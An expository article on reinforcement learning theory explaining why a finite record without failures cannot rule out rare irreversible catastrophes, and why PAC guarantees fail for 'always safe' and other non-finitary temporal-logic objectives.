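# Unobserved rare transitions and the limits of guaranteeing that a learner avoids catastrophe

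## Environments, learners and guarantees

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies programs that learn how to act from the consequences of their actions. Suppose such a program controls a machine that has carried out one manoeuvre 100,000 times without harm. If the manoeuvre wrecked the machine one time in a thousand, a record like this would be almost impossible, so it is strong evidence against a risk that large. It is very weak evidence against a risk of one in a million, because a manoeuvre with that risk has about a 90 per cent chance of producing the same record. Over the next million runs, that manoeuvre would have about a 63 per cent chance of wrecking the machine.

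How much this matters depends on whether the machine can be rebuilt after a wreck. If it can't, everything it would have done later is lost too. Rarity and irreversibility are therefore separate difficulties. Even someone with a free, perfect simulator would have trouble with rarity, because the simulator would also run for a very long time without showing a failure. If a learner has only one machine, irreversibility is a problem even when the manoeuvre fails one time in three, since the learner would find out by losing the machine.

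### The machine as an environment

The standard model of such a situation is the Markov decision process, or environment for short. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines an environment as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. A transition is one step from a state, under an action, to a next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, and it may use the present state alone or everything that has happened so far. The learner does not know the probabilities, but it usually knows the states, the actions and the starting state.

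A machine with three states is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

| Present state | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| working or resting | run | working with probability 1 − p, destroyed with probability p |
| working or resting | rest | resting with probability 1 − q, destroyed with probability q |
| destroyed | run or rest | destroyed |

The machine starts out working, and the only things the learner does not know are the numbers p and q. A learner that has to discover its environment cannot assume that doing nothing is safe and set q to zero, because a machine left idle can freeze or rust. The 100,000 harmless runs provide evidence about p but not about q.

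A trap is a set of states that no policy can leave and in which the objective is out of reach. The destroyed state is a trap, and entering a trap is a catastrophe. Both conditions are needed. A resting machine produces nothing, but it isn't in a trap, because one run action can put it back to work. A state that no policy can leave may also be an excellent place to be. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gives an example with the same structure as the destroyed machine but a good outcome, in which the learner stays in a worthless state until, with a small probability at each step, it moves permanently into a state with a high payoff.

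*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, whatever its scale. Its examples include serious medical errors and the crash of a robotic vehicle.

Much of the classical theory rules out traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that from any state, some policy reaches any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) put this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They rightly object that authors present the assumption as a harmless technicality when most physical systems violate it. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover by itself after a crash. They add that requiring guaranteed recovery would be too strict for most environments, because some very unlikely sequence of events can nearly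 always break the system.

### Where the observations come from

How a learner gets its observations matters at least as much as how many it gets. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the main possibilities. The most convenient is a generative model, a sampler that returns a next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner can draw a million samples of what follows when the working machine runs, without risk to any real machine. A physical simulator can serve as a generative model if its probabilities match those of the real machine. But if its builders did not know about a rare fault, the simulator will not produce it, however many samples the learner draws.

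With resets, the learner acts in the environment itself but can return to the starting state at any time. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) describe this access as two functions, one that takes a step and one that resets. A catastrophe then ends only the current attempt and gives the learner a data point. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists an intermediate arrangement in which the learner can return to any state it has already visited.

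The hardest case is a single life without resets, which Kakade calls "one unbroken chain of experience". The learner would learn most about the danger by observing the catastrophe itself, but it could make no useful observations after that.

A learner with a generative model can imitate one with resets, and a learner with resets can imitate one without them by never resetting. So a proof that something is impossible even with a generative model applies to all three kinds of access, which is why Yang and colleagues state their negative result (on objectives with no time limit) for that setting. Positive results do not carry over in the same way, because a method that works well with resets may fail badly without them.

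*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark in which experimenters can make a task less reversible by degrees. It contains a trap, a region whose inward force exceeds what the machine's actuators can deliver. As the task became less reversible, the trap steadily absorbed every method that had to learn without resets, including methods that learn to undo their own moves and methods designed for safety. Learners with resets continued to learn stably. Such a trap need not be hard to enter by accident, so the result is evidence about irreversibility but provides little evidence about rarity.

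### Three things one might promise

A guarantee about a learner can concern its final policy, the accidents it has while learning, or its total loss during learning.

The guarantee about the final policy is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". It requires that, after a number of samples fixed in advance, the learned policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the objective is to keep the machine intact forever, and a policy's score is its probability of doing so. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the probability that a training run yields a policy more than five percentage points short of the best possible score is then at most 1%. Yang and colleagues let the number of samples depend polynomially on 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. It can't depend on the transition probabilities, so the same number must suffice however small those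 probabilities are.

A PAC guarantee does not limit what happens during training, so a learner with resets could wreck a thousand machines and still meet it. For a learner without resets, Kearns and Singh prove that, under discounted rewards (which count for less the later they come), their algorithm halts in some state with a policy that is nearly optimal *from that state on*. They settle for this because a learner cannot make up for its "youthful mistakes" under such rewards. But all policies are equally good once the machine is destroyed, so a learner that has destroyed its machine still satisfies the condition.

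Safe exploration means learning with few or no accidents. Moldovan and Abbeel formalize this by supposing that someone recalls the learner at a random moment. A policy is δ-safe if, under the learner's own beliefs about the environment, the learner could then return home with probability at least δ. This δ is a probability of success and is set close to 1, unlike the δ in a PAC guarantee, which is a probability of failure set close to 0. Plaut (2025) says in *Learning When Not to Learn* that there is still little theoretical work on learning without ever making an irreparable error.

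Regret is the shortfall of what a learner obtains, while learning, against a stated comparison policy. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define it after T steps as

Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T),

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards the learner collects and ρ* is the best average reward per step that any policy can achieve in the long run. Let the machine earn 1 for every step of work, and suppose that running is in fact harmless and resting is not. Running all the time is then the best policy, and ρ* is 1. A learner that rests for 100 steps out of curiosity, survives and goes back to work has a regret of 100, however long it carries on. If the machine is in ruins from step 101 onwards and has worked until then, the regret after 100,000 steps is 99,900 and still rising by one per step.

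The usual aim is sublinear regret, meaning that the average shortfall per step goes to zero as T grows. The ruined machine fails that test only because Auer and colleagues compare the learner with the optimal policy on the optimal policy's own path. They note that other work measures the shortfall along the path the learner actually took. By that measure, a destroyed machine adds no further regret, because nothing better was available from that state.

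Sublinear regret can also be too weak a guarantee because it adds up risks that compound. Suppose the payoff of each step is the chance of getting through it without catastrophe, and a learner takes a one per cent risk at each of 10,000 steps where a completely safe action was available. Its summed regret is 100, the square root of the number of steps, which is usually considered a good rate. Its chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is below one in 10⁴³. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances instead of adding them, and require the total regret to go to zero as well as the average.

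### Every environment in the class

Each of these kinds of guarantee covers a whole class of environments. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) requires the algorithm to return a near-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ on every environment where it is run. Success on most environments, or on those engineers tend to meet, is a weaker claim.

Whoever gives the guarantee must name the number of samples before the environment is chosen. If the class contains the three-state machine for every value of p and q, then for any number of samples it contains a machine with p so small that the rare transition will almost certainly not appear in the record.

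For many purposes, the risk from a machine with p = 10⁻¹⁵ can be ignored, since it is negligible over a service life of a million runs. But ignoring it changes the guarantee, either by replacing "for ever" with a limited period or by removing some environments from the class, for instance by assuming that no nonzero transition probability falls below a known minimum. Both changes can be reasonable, but neither follows from the observations, so each needs a separate justification.

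### Writing the objective down

Theorems about whether a learner achieves its goal require an exact statement of that goal. A specification language is a formal notation for stating which courses of events count as success. The best known in this field is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to verify that systems behave as intended. Its formulas combine statements about the present state using "not", "and", "or" and a few operators for time: X (at the next step), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). For example, "Always avoid the destroyed state" becomes G ¬destroyed, where ¬ means "not". Any infinite course of events either satisfies or violates a formula, and a policy's value is the probability that the course of events it produces satisfies the formula. LTL is attractive partly because a formula is close to the English statement of a goal, whereas numerical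 rewards that encode the same goal are notoriously hard to get right.

The same goal can also be expressed as a reward of 1 for every step at which the machine is not destroyed, and 0 otherwise. One then has to choose how to combine an infinite series of rewards into a single value. A discounted reward multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some γ below 1, so rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing. An average reward takes the mean over the first T steps as T grows without limit.

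Discounted reward and the probability of avoiding destruction for ever can rank policies in opposite ways. In a variant of the example, shutting the machine down destroys it one time in a hundred, but otherwise it is safe for as long as it stays off, while each step of running carries a risk of one in 100,000. Shutting down and staying down avoids destruction for ever with probability 0.99, while running all the time does so with probability zero, because the risk is repeated without end. Yet with γ = 0.99 the discounted reward is about 99.0 for shutting down and 99.9 for running, so a learner that maximises it will keep running. A γ closer to 1 reverses the ranking, but a smaller risk per step then reverses it back. Alur and colleagues prove that in some environments, no discounted reward chosen without knowing the transition probabilities has the right optimal policy for every possible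 value of those probabilities. Their proof is for the objective of eventually reaching a goal, but they note that it adapts easily to safety.

Average reward gives the right values in the example, 0.99 for shutting down and zero for running. It equals the probability of never being destroyed, and Alur and colleagues show that such a translation always exists for objectives of this kind. If the machine could leave the forbidden state, the reward must depend on a small memory of whether the machine has ever been there. But an exact translation has the same problem as the original objective. In the unaltered machine, running for ever has an average reward of 1 if p is zero and 0 if p is positive, and no finite record of harmless runs can establish whether p is zero.

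## Two environments that a finite record cannot tell apart

The problem with the three-state machine also arises in larger environments. Let A be any environment with an action that, in some state, never leads into a trap. Let B be a copy of A except that this action, when taken in that state, enters a trap with probability p and does what it did in A with probability 1 − p. We call the changed action the suspect action.

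Suppose a learner in B uses the suspect action N times. Each use independently misses the trap with probability 1 − p, so the record stays clean with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. A clean record from B looks just like a record from A. The learner chooses using only its record and perhaps some coin tosses of its own, so it behaves the same way after a clean record in B as after the same record in A.

### The same random draws

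This can be made exact by running one copy of the learner in A and another in B on the same random numbers. Each use of the suspect action draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. If u is below p, the action enters the trap in B. Otherwise, a second draw picks the same next state in both environments. All other transitions and the learners' own random choices also use shared draws.

Both copies start with an empty record and make the same choice whenever their records agree. The environments return the same next states until some u falls below p, so the copies' records and choices stay identical until then. If the suspect action is used at most N times, the probability that any u falls below p is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is never more than Np. Sharing the draws, a technique called coupling, does not change the probabilities either copy faces in its own environment.

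It follows that any event that depends only on the record and the coin tosses, such as the learner's declaring the action safe, has nearly the same probability in A as in B. The largest possible gap between the two probabilities is the total variation distance, and after exactly N uses it is

TV = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ Np.

The coupling shows that the distance cannot be larger, and it cannot be smaller because a clean record has probability 1 in A and (1 − p)ᴺ in B.

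This limits every test for the danger. A test can raise a false alarm in A or miss the danger in B, and the probabilities of these two errors must add up to at least 1 − TV, which here is (1 − p)ᴺ. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) includes a short proof of the general inequality, which holds for any two fully specified hypotheses. For comparison, a test that ignores the data and always answers "safe" has error probabilities that add up to exactly 1.

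### The numbers

In the opening example, p is one in a million and N is 100,000. About 90 per cent of learners in B would collect a clean record, so the error probabilities of the best possible test still add up to about 0.9. If a learner in B with a clean record then uses the action ten million more times, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.000045. The clean record does not improve that chance, because each use is independent of the ones before.

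With the same 100,000 observed uses and the same ten million later ones, other values of p give the following:

| p | Record is clean | Later uses end in catastrophe | Clean record, then catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | over 99.99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 36.8% | over 99.99% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90.5% | over 99.99% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.0% | 63.2% | 62.6% |
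| 1 in 100 million | 99.9% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

A large risk tends to show up in the record, and a very small one may not matter within ten million uses. The difficult risks are those where p is small compared with 1/(number of past uses) but not small compared with 1/(number of future uses). This range widens as the number of future uses grows relative to the number of past uses. If future uses are unlimited, the range has no lower limit above zero.

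*Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2016) gives a related example without a trap. Two sources emit the letters a and b at random, one evenly and the other with a bias. However slight the bias, the total variation distance between the distributions of their infinite sequences is 1, the largest possible value, because the long-run share of b's identifies the biased source. The same is true of environments A and B if the learner never stops using the suspect action. Their finite records are nearly alike, but over an unlimited future the learner ends in the trap with probability 1 in one environment and probability 0 in the other.

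### The order of the quantifiers

It is still possible to tell A from B with enough data. If p is one in a million, three million draws from a generative model will include at least one catastrophe with a probability of about 95 per cent. Let δ be the acceptable probability of missing the danger.

- For every p above zero there is an N such that (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ.
- There is an N such that, for every p above zero, (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ.

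The first is true for every positive δ, but the second is false for every δ below 1 because, for any fixed N, (1 − p)ᴺ approaches 1 as p approaches 0. So "no learner can distinguish A from B" means that no learner with a sample size fixed in advance can distinguish them for every p.

Letting the learner decide when it has seen enough does not help, because it must still stop at some point in A to give an answer there. Suppose that in A it stops within 50 million steps 99 per cent of the time, and let p be one in 50 billion. Over 50 million steps, the copy in B meets the trap with a probability of at most one in a thousand, so it nearly always stops with the same clean record and gives the same answer. Daca and colleagues use this step in proving that no procedure that is sure to finish can estimate the total variation distance between two unknown sources. They first fix how long the procedure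 usually runs, then choose a bias too small to show in that time.

A learner that never has to stop can do better. Alur and colleagues separate PAC guarantees from convergence in the limit, which requires only that the learner's successive policies approach the best value with probability 1, with no bound on how long this takes. Consider a learner that samples from a generative model forever and recommends the suspect action until a sample enters the trap. Its recommendation is right from the start in A, and in B it becomes right after the first simulated catastrophe, which is certain to happen eventually. But however long the learner runs without a simulated catastrophe, no one can conclude that one will never happen.

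For some questions about unseen events, no method can meet even this weaker demand. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, study the total probability of all outcomes that have not yet appeared in a sample. They prove that no estimator of this quantity is accurate to within a small percentage for every distribution, even if the sample size may depend on the distribution. Their proof also uses a coupling. With a small probability that does not shrink to zero as the samples grow, two samples from different distributions are identical while the true missing probabilities are in the ratio 7 to 5, so any estimator must be wrong about at least one of them. Their problem is harder because the missing probability changes as data accumulate. The more common outcomes appear and only rarer ones remain unseen, whereas the p of environment B is fixed.

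### Where caution helps and where it doesn't

Suppose the machine has a fast mode that earns 1 per step and a slow mode that earns one half, and the learner knows that the slow mode is harmless but not whether the fast mode is. In environment A the fast mode is best, with a long-run average of 1. In environment B the fast mode eventually wrecks the machine, which brings its average down to zero, so the slow mode is best. A learner whose record contains no wreck has to treat the two environments alike, so it can't be near the best in both. It can avoid the harm by staying in slow mode, but if the environment is A, it gives up half a unit per step forever and never finds out that the fast mode was safe. If the only objective is to keep the machine intact, the slow mode is best in both environments and the learner needs no data.

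The earlier machine that can only run or rest has a symmetric pair of possible environments, where either action may be the dangerous one. In one environment, running wrecks the machine with probability p and resting is harmless; in the other, the two actions are swapped. The objective is to keep the machine intact forever. In each environment, always taking the harmless action is a perfect policy.

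No policy does well in both environments. Over an unlimited future, a policy must use at least one of the two actions infinitely often. If it runs infinitely often, it has no chance of survival where running is dangerous, and if it rests infinitely often, it has none where resting is dangerous. Its chances of survival in the two environments therefore add up to at most 1. A policy that tosses a coin once and sticks with the result has a one-half chance of survival in each, and no policy can guarantee more. Alternating between the actions forever leads to the trap in both.

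Data help only if they happen to contain a catastrophe. To see by how much, compare both environments with a third in which both actions are harmless. There, the chance that the learner settles on a policy within ε of the best for the first environment, plus the chance that it does so for the second, is at most 1 (for any ε below one half). For at least one of the two, then, it settles on a bad policy at least half the time. Any clean record of N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ times as likely in that environment as in the harmless one. So the learner fails there with a probability of at least

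½ (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a million and N is 100,000, that is 45 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent would take about 3.9 million samples, or about 3.9 billion if p is one in a billion. Yang and colleagues build their impossibility theorems on symmetric pairs of environments, as do Alur and colleagues.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a symmetric pair of environments in which the danger isn't rare. In the first, one action earns 1 per step, and the other leads immediately to a state that earns nothing and has no exit. The second is the same with the actions swapped. One draw from a generative model would identify the environment, but a learner that cannot start over and has no other information can only guess. Irreversibility alone therefore rules out a guarantee of avoiding the trap, whereas rarity alone did so in the earlier examples, where the learner could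 sample without risk.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument has five premises: the data are finite, the learner knows no positive lower bound on p, the danger has no warning signs, the learner has no outside source of knowledge, and future use is unlimited. Each premise is false in some ordinary situation.

The argument assumes that the data stop accumulating while the machine stays in use. Suppose instead that a faithful simulator makes 1,000 draws of the suspect action before each real use, for as long as the machine is in service, and that the machine gives up the action as soon as a simulated run fails. The probability that the machine fails before the simulator is then at most one in 1,001, whatever p is, because the real draw comes last in each round of 1,001 equally risky draws and is therefore the least likely to be the first failure. The record is still finite at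 any given moment, but it grows in proportion to the number of real uses. This bound relies on the simulator being faithful, meaning that it has the same p as the machine.

A lower bound on p is available when the source of the randomness is known. A program that picks its next state by drawing one of 1,000 equally likely numbers has no nonzero transition probability below one in 1,000. If the suspect action were dangerous, trying it 4,603 times would reveal the danger with 99 per cent probability. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) assumes such a bound because its learner may not take an action until it knows every state the action could lead to, which no finite number of samples can establish without the bound. A finite environment always has a smallest nonzero transition probability, so a bound always exists, and the paper's assumption is that the learner knows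 one.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) makes the same assumption and applies it to dangers several steps away. It counts an action as unsafe if the action can cause damage directly or lead to a state that the algorithm has already declared unsafe. Each trial of an unsafe action therefore has at least the minimum probability of revealing the danger. This bound would not help with the two sources of Daca and colleagues, who assume a minimum probability and still get an impossibility, because their example relies on a tiny difference between two probabilities that are both close to one half.

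A warning sign helps a learner only if the learner has some reason to connect it with the danger. Suppose one run in a thousand makes the dangerous machine overheat, and one overheating in a thousand wrecks it. The risk per run is still about one in a million, but 100,000 runs will produce about 100 overheatings, and the chance of seeing none is below one in 10⁴³. If a harmless machine never overheats, the learner can almost certainly tell the two machines apart before anything breaks. If a harmless machine overheats just as often but always cools down again, the learner usually still cannot tell them apart after 100,000 runs, because the dangerous machine has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 overheatings.

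A reason to favor one environment over the other usually comes from outside the record. A mechanic who opens a machine's casing may find a cracked pin without ever running the machine. Kosoy points out that for any task a person can accomplish, somebody already has the knowledge needed to avoid the traps, and that the challenge is to get that knowledge into the algorithm.

Finally, exposure may be limited. If the machine retires after 1,000 more runs, a risk of one in a million per run adds up to about 0.1 per cent. With 100,000 observed runs and 1,000 to come, the probability of a clean record followed by a catastrophe is below 0.4 per cent for every value of p, because a risk large enough to matter over 1,000 runs would probably have caused a catastrophe in the first 100,000. A single N therefore suffices for every p when future exposure is limited. Moldovan and Abbeel make the related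 point that safety depends on how often a policy visits a state as well as on which states it visits, so a list of permitted states and actions cannot define it.

### Is this only a worst case?

The argument picks p after seeing N, and one may object that no one in practice faces an opponent who does that. The argument indeed doesn't show that clean records usually come before catastrophes, or that any real machine has a p in the bad range. But it doesn't depend on one contrived value of p. In the table above, every p from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million gives at least a one-in-three chance of a clean record followed by catastrophe.

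Averaging over possible environments avoids having to assume the worst case, but it requires choosing a weight for each environment. Suppose one engineer starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 100,000 clean runs, she calculates a 99 per cent probability of catastrophe in the next ten million. A colleague starts with a probability of one half that p is exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly between 0 and 1. From the same record, he calculates a probability of about one in 100,000. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the two started with different priors and the data can hardly separate p = 0 from very small values of p. Either prior may be reasonable, but it has to be justified by something other than the clean record.

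Averaging transition probabilities across possible environments before assessing safety can also make an unsafe policy look safe. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a case with two equally likely environments. If a robot that tries to return home always succeeds in one environment and never in the other, for example, its chance of ever getting home is one half. In the averaged model, each attempt has an even chance of success, so the robot almost surely gets home if it keeps trying.

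Statisticians face the same choice between a guarantee for one model and a guarantee for a whole class of models. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, argue for covering the whole class because researchers typically don't know every aspect of the model. One of their cases is estimating the effect of a programme, such as summer school, from a jump in outcomes at a test-score cutoff. A real jump and a very steep slope can produce almost the same finite data. In simulations modelled on a published application, they found that the usual test could give false positives more often than its stated rate, even under sensible restrictions. This evidence comes from another field, but it suggests that such constructions can matter in ordinary work.

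### The problem of induction

Another objection is that the argument about A and B merely restates the problem of induction. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of past observations can prove that the future will resemble the past. If the argument does no more than this, it would seem to rule out learning anything from experience, so it is probably flawed.

The argument resembles Hume's, but it assumes what he questioned. It takes for granted that the transition probabilities never change and that the learner knows this. On that assumption, a sample size fixed in advance of about 2.65 million is enough to estimate p to within 0.001 with 99 per cent confidence, whatever p is. But no fixed sample size is enough to distinguish a p of zero from every positive p. This doesn't matter for many purposes, but it does for an objective under which even the smallest positive p,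 over endless repetition, changes a policy's value from 1 to zero.

The argument has a precedent in statistics. As Bertanha and Moreira recount, Bahadur and Savage showed in 1956 that if the class of possible distributions is rich enough, no test for whether a mean is exactly zero detects every nonzero mean more often than it raises false alarms. Kraft had published a theorem in 1955, credited to Le Cam, that a test can beat its own false-alarm rate by some fixed margin against all the alternatives if and only if the two sets of hypotheses, with all their mixtures included, are a positive total variation distance apart. The distance between A and the family of all B's is zero, because 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ approaches zero as p does.

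The mixtures matter because a test can fail even when no single alternative is close to the hypothesis being tested. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) gives an example in which the data are a single number. Under the first hypothesis, the number is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Under the two alternatives, it is drawn uniformly from only the lower half or only the upper half of that range. Each alternative is far from the first hypothesis, but an equal mixture of the two is identical to it, so no test can have a detection rate above its false-alarm rate against both.

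Restricting the class makes inference possible again. Bertanha and Moreira note that the difficulty with jumps and slopes disappears once one limits how steeply outcomes can vary on either side of the cutoff. Assuming a minimum transition probability removes the corresponding difficulty for A and B. Mossel and Ohannessian report that the missing probability can be learned with a standard estimator when the distribution has a heavy enough tail, meaning that the probabilities of rarer outcomes do not fall too fast. Learning about rare events is therefore possible under assumptions about the class, and people routinely make such assumptions. The argument is only that a finite clean record cannot replace them.

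### The cautious learner

In the lopsided pair, a learner can avoid the trap by refusing anything it has not proved safe, but it then gives up half the machine's output. If it instead uses the fast mode infinitely often, however rarely, it ends in the trap with probability 1 in environment B. If it uses the fast mode only finitely many times, its long-run average in environment A does not rise. So no fixed schedule of fast and slow steps raises the average in A without making a catastrophe certain in B. The learner could instead toss a coin once, at the start, and use the fast mode forever if it comes up heads. This raises the expected average in A from 0.5 to 0.75, but in B it wrecks the machine half the time.

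*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves something similar for a much wider class of environments, which need not have finitely many states or fixed transition probabilities. The result applies to an agent whose policy is guaranteed, in every environment that a computer could describe, to approach the best policy available from the agent's current situation. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an untried course of action might always turn out to be better. As a result, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about.

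If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". The proof assumes that the environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. A cautious agent can avoid both outcomes, but only by giving up the guarantee that it will eventually act optimally in every such environment.

Caution cannot help in the symmetric pair, because the learner must act at each step and avoiding one suspect action means taking the other. Kosoy concludes that a learner cannot overcome the problem without prior knowledge of the environment, and her example supports this even when the dangerous action causes catastrophe the first time it is taken.

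## Which objectives the argument affects

A record with no failures cannot rule out a small enough risk of failure, whatever the objective, but the objective determines how much harm this does. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each run, and a learner estimates that chance as zero. If the objective is for the machine to survive its next thousand runs, the learner overestimates the chance of success by about one in a million. If the objective is for it to survive forever, the learner estimates the chance of success as one when it is actually zero.

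The data cannot reveal the rare transition, whatever the learner's goal, because of the limits of sampling. But the conclusion that the learner will therefore choose a bad policy depends on the goal. It holds only when a tiny change in a transition probability can make the value of a policy jump.

Such jumps occur even in Markov chains, which are environments without actions. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) reports a 2020 result by Bazille and colleagues that no one can learn a chain's transition probabilities so well that the learned chain and the true one agree on every behaviour that first-order logic can describe. A simple case shows why one would expect this. If one chain never leaves its starting state and another leaves it with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ per step, their transition probabilities are almost the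 same, but eventually leaving is impossible in the first and certain in the second.

### How a tiny error reverses the best action

Alur and colleagues make the idea of a jump precise. Two environments are η-close if they have the same states, actions and starting state, and each transition probability differs by at most η. An objective is robust if, for every environment and every tolerance ε, there is some η above zero such that the best policy for any η-close environment performs within ε of the best policy in the original environment. With a robust objective, a learner can do well even if its model is slightly wrong.

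Staying safe forever is not a robust objective. In a counterexample that Alur and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Littman and others, two transition probabilities both equal 1, and always taking the first action achieves the goal with certainty. If both probabilities fall to 1 − η, however small η is, the best policy takes the second action instead. That policy has no chance of success in the original environment.

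A variant of the machine behaves in the same way. Running keeps it working with probability 1 − η and otherwise destroys it. Refitting destroys it with probability 1 − η and otherwise makes it indestructible. If η is zero, running is safe and refitting always destroys the machine. If η is one in a billion, running forever is also certain to destroy it, while refitting has a one in a billion chance of making it indestructible, so the best policy is to refit at once. A learner that believed η was one in a billion when it was really zero would therefore refit on its first move and destroy a machine it could have run safely forever.

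A clean record encourages the opposite mistake, which is to treat a small risk as zero. In the earlier example, shutting the machine down destroys it one time in 100, while running it destroys it one time in 100,000 at each step. A learner that estimates the risk of running as zero will keep the machine running until it is destroyed. Any estimate above zero would have led the learner to shut it down, so an error smaller than the true risk does no harm here. But the learner doesn't know the true risk, so it doesn't know how accurate its estimate has to be.

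### No sample size is enough for "always"

Alur and colleagues use this argument to prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications. Their proof uses a machine that starts at one site and can either stay there or move to a second site, from which it cannot return. In environment 1, staying is harmless, but the second site destroys the machine with probability η at each step. In environment 2, the second site is harmless, but staying at the first destroys the machine with probability η at each step. The proof compares these with a third environment, in which both sites are harmless.

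For any ε below one half, a policy within ε of the best in environment 1 must stay forever with probability at least 1 − ε, because moving is eventually fatal. Environment 2 produces no unusual observations before the accident, so the same policy keeps staying there and is destroyed with probability at least 1 − ε, although moving at once would have been perfectly safe. Every policy therefore falls more than ε short of the best in at least one of the two environments.

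The rest is a counting argument. In Alur and colleagues' setup, the learner outputs a policy after every step, and they count how many of these outputs are bad over the whole run. With high probability, a PAC algorithm must keep this count to at most N, a number fixed in advance. Suppose a learner could guarantee at most one million bad outputs with probability 0.9.

1. Run the learner in the harmless environment and look at its first 2,000,001 announcements. Each is bad for environment 1 or for environment 2, so more than a million are bad for at least one of them. No single run can keep the promise for both.
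2. Let η be one in 20 million. In environment 1, the first 2,000,001 samples then contain no accident with probability above 0.9, and such a run is indistinguishable from a run in the harmless environment.
3. The learner keeps its promise in environment 1 with probability at least 0.9. With probability at least 0.8, then, it keeps the promise and also meets no accident. A run in the harmless environment is at least as likely to produce the same announcements.
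4. The same holds for environment 2. In the harmless environment, the learner would have to keep the promise for environment 1 with probability at least 0.8 and for environment 2 with probability at least 0.8. The two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to 1.6.

A larger N only requires a smaller η. The argument also rules out PAC algorithms for average reward, because with a suitable reward function the average reward equals the probability of staying safe forever. Alur and colleagues say that the proof can be modified to cover reaching a goal.

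*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses one small environment to show that the argument applies to both average reward and objectives written as logical formulas. The goal is to remain in the starting state for ever, and one of two actions leaves that state with probability p. The paper attributes the difficulty to how long a policy must run before its behaviour resembles its behaviour over an infinite period, a time that grows as p shrinks. Its algorithm achieves a PAC guarantee by taking a measure of that time as an extra input.

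### The formulas that can be learned

Alur and colleagues prove that at least one safety specification cannot be learned. Yang and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists for a formula of linear temporal logic if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if its truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps H, so any two courses of events that agree for the first H steps either both satisfy it or both violate it. For example, "safe for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "always safe" is not.

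Many ordinary goals are not finitary, including three classic control tasks that the paper expresses as formulas: a pole on a cart always stays up, a car eventually reaches its goal, and a pendulum eventually stays up for good. In practice, an engineer would usually put a time limit on each task, which would make it learnable.

The proof of impossibility begins with the formula "eventually reach h". In state g, the machine has two actions. One leads to the good state h with probability p, the other leads to the bad state q with probability p, and otherwise the machine stays in g. The proof pairs this environment with a second one in which the two actions are swapped. Always choosing the action that leads to h reaches h with certainty, and the learner can identify that action from a single departure from g, whether to h or to q.

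For any policy, the probabilities of reaching h in the two environments add up to exactly 1. Whichever step takes the machine out of g, the policy's action at that step is right in one environment and wrong in the other. As in the pair where either running or resting is dangerous, the learner therefore fails in one of the two with a probability of at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ after N samples. To keep this down to δ, it needs

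N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The bound grows without limit as p approaches zero. It is exact for this pair, because a learner that draws N samples in g, takes the revealed action if it sees a departure, and otherwise chooses by coin toss fails with probability ½(1 − p)ᴺ.

A generative model does not help, because the proof does not depend on how the learner reached g. It depends only on the number of draws that could have shown a departure, which is at most N even if the learner takes every draw from g. A generative model lets the learner sample from g without having to reach it and without the harm of ending up in q, but each draw still reveals the answer only with probability p.

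Yang and colleagues extend the result to other formulas using what they call uncommittable words. These are infinite sequences that end in a repeating pattern and for which no finite number of steps settles whether the formula is satisfied. For example, a machine that is safe at every step satisfies "always safe", but one accident after any number of safe steps would violate it. Similarly, a machine that never reaches its goal violates "eventually reach the goal", even though at every step it could still have gone on to reach it.

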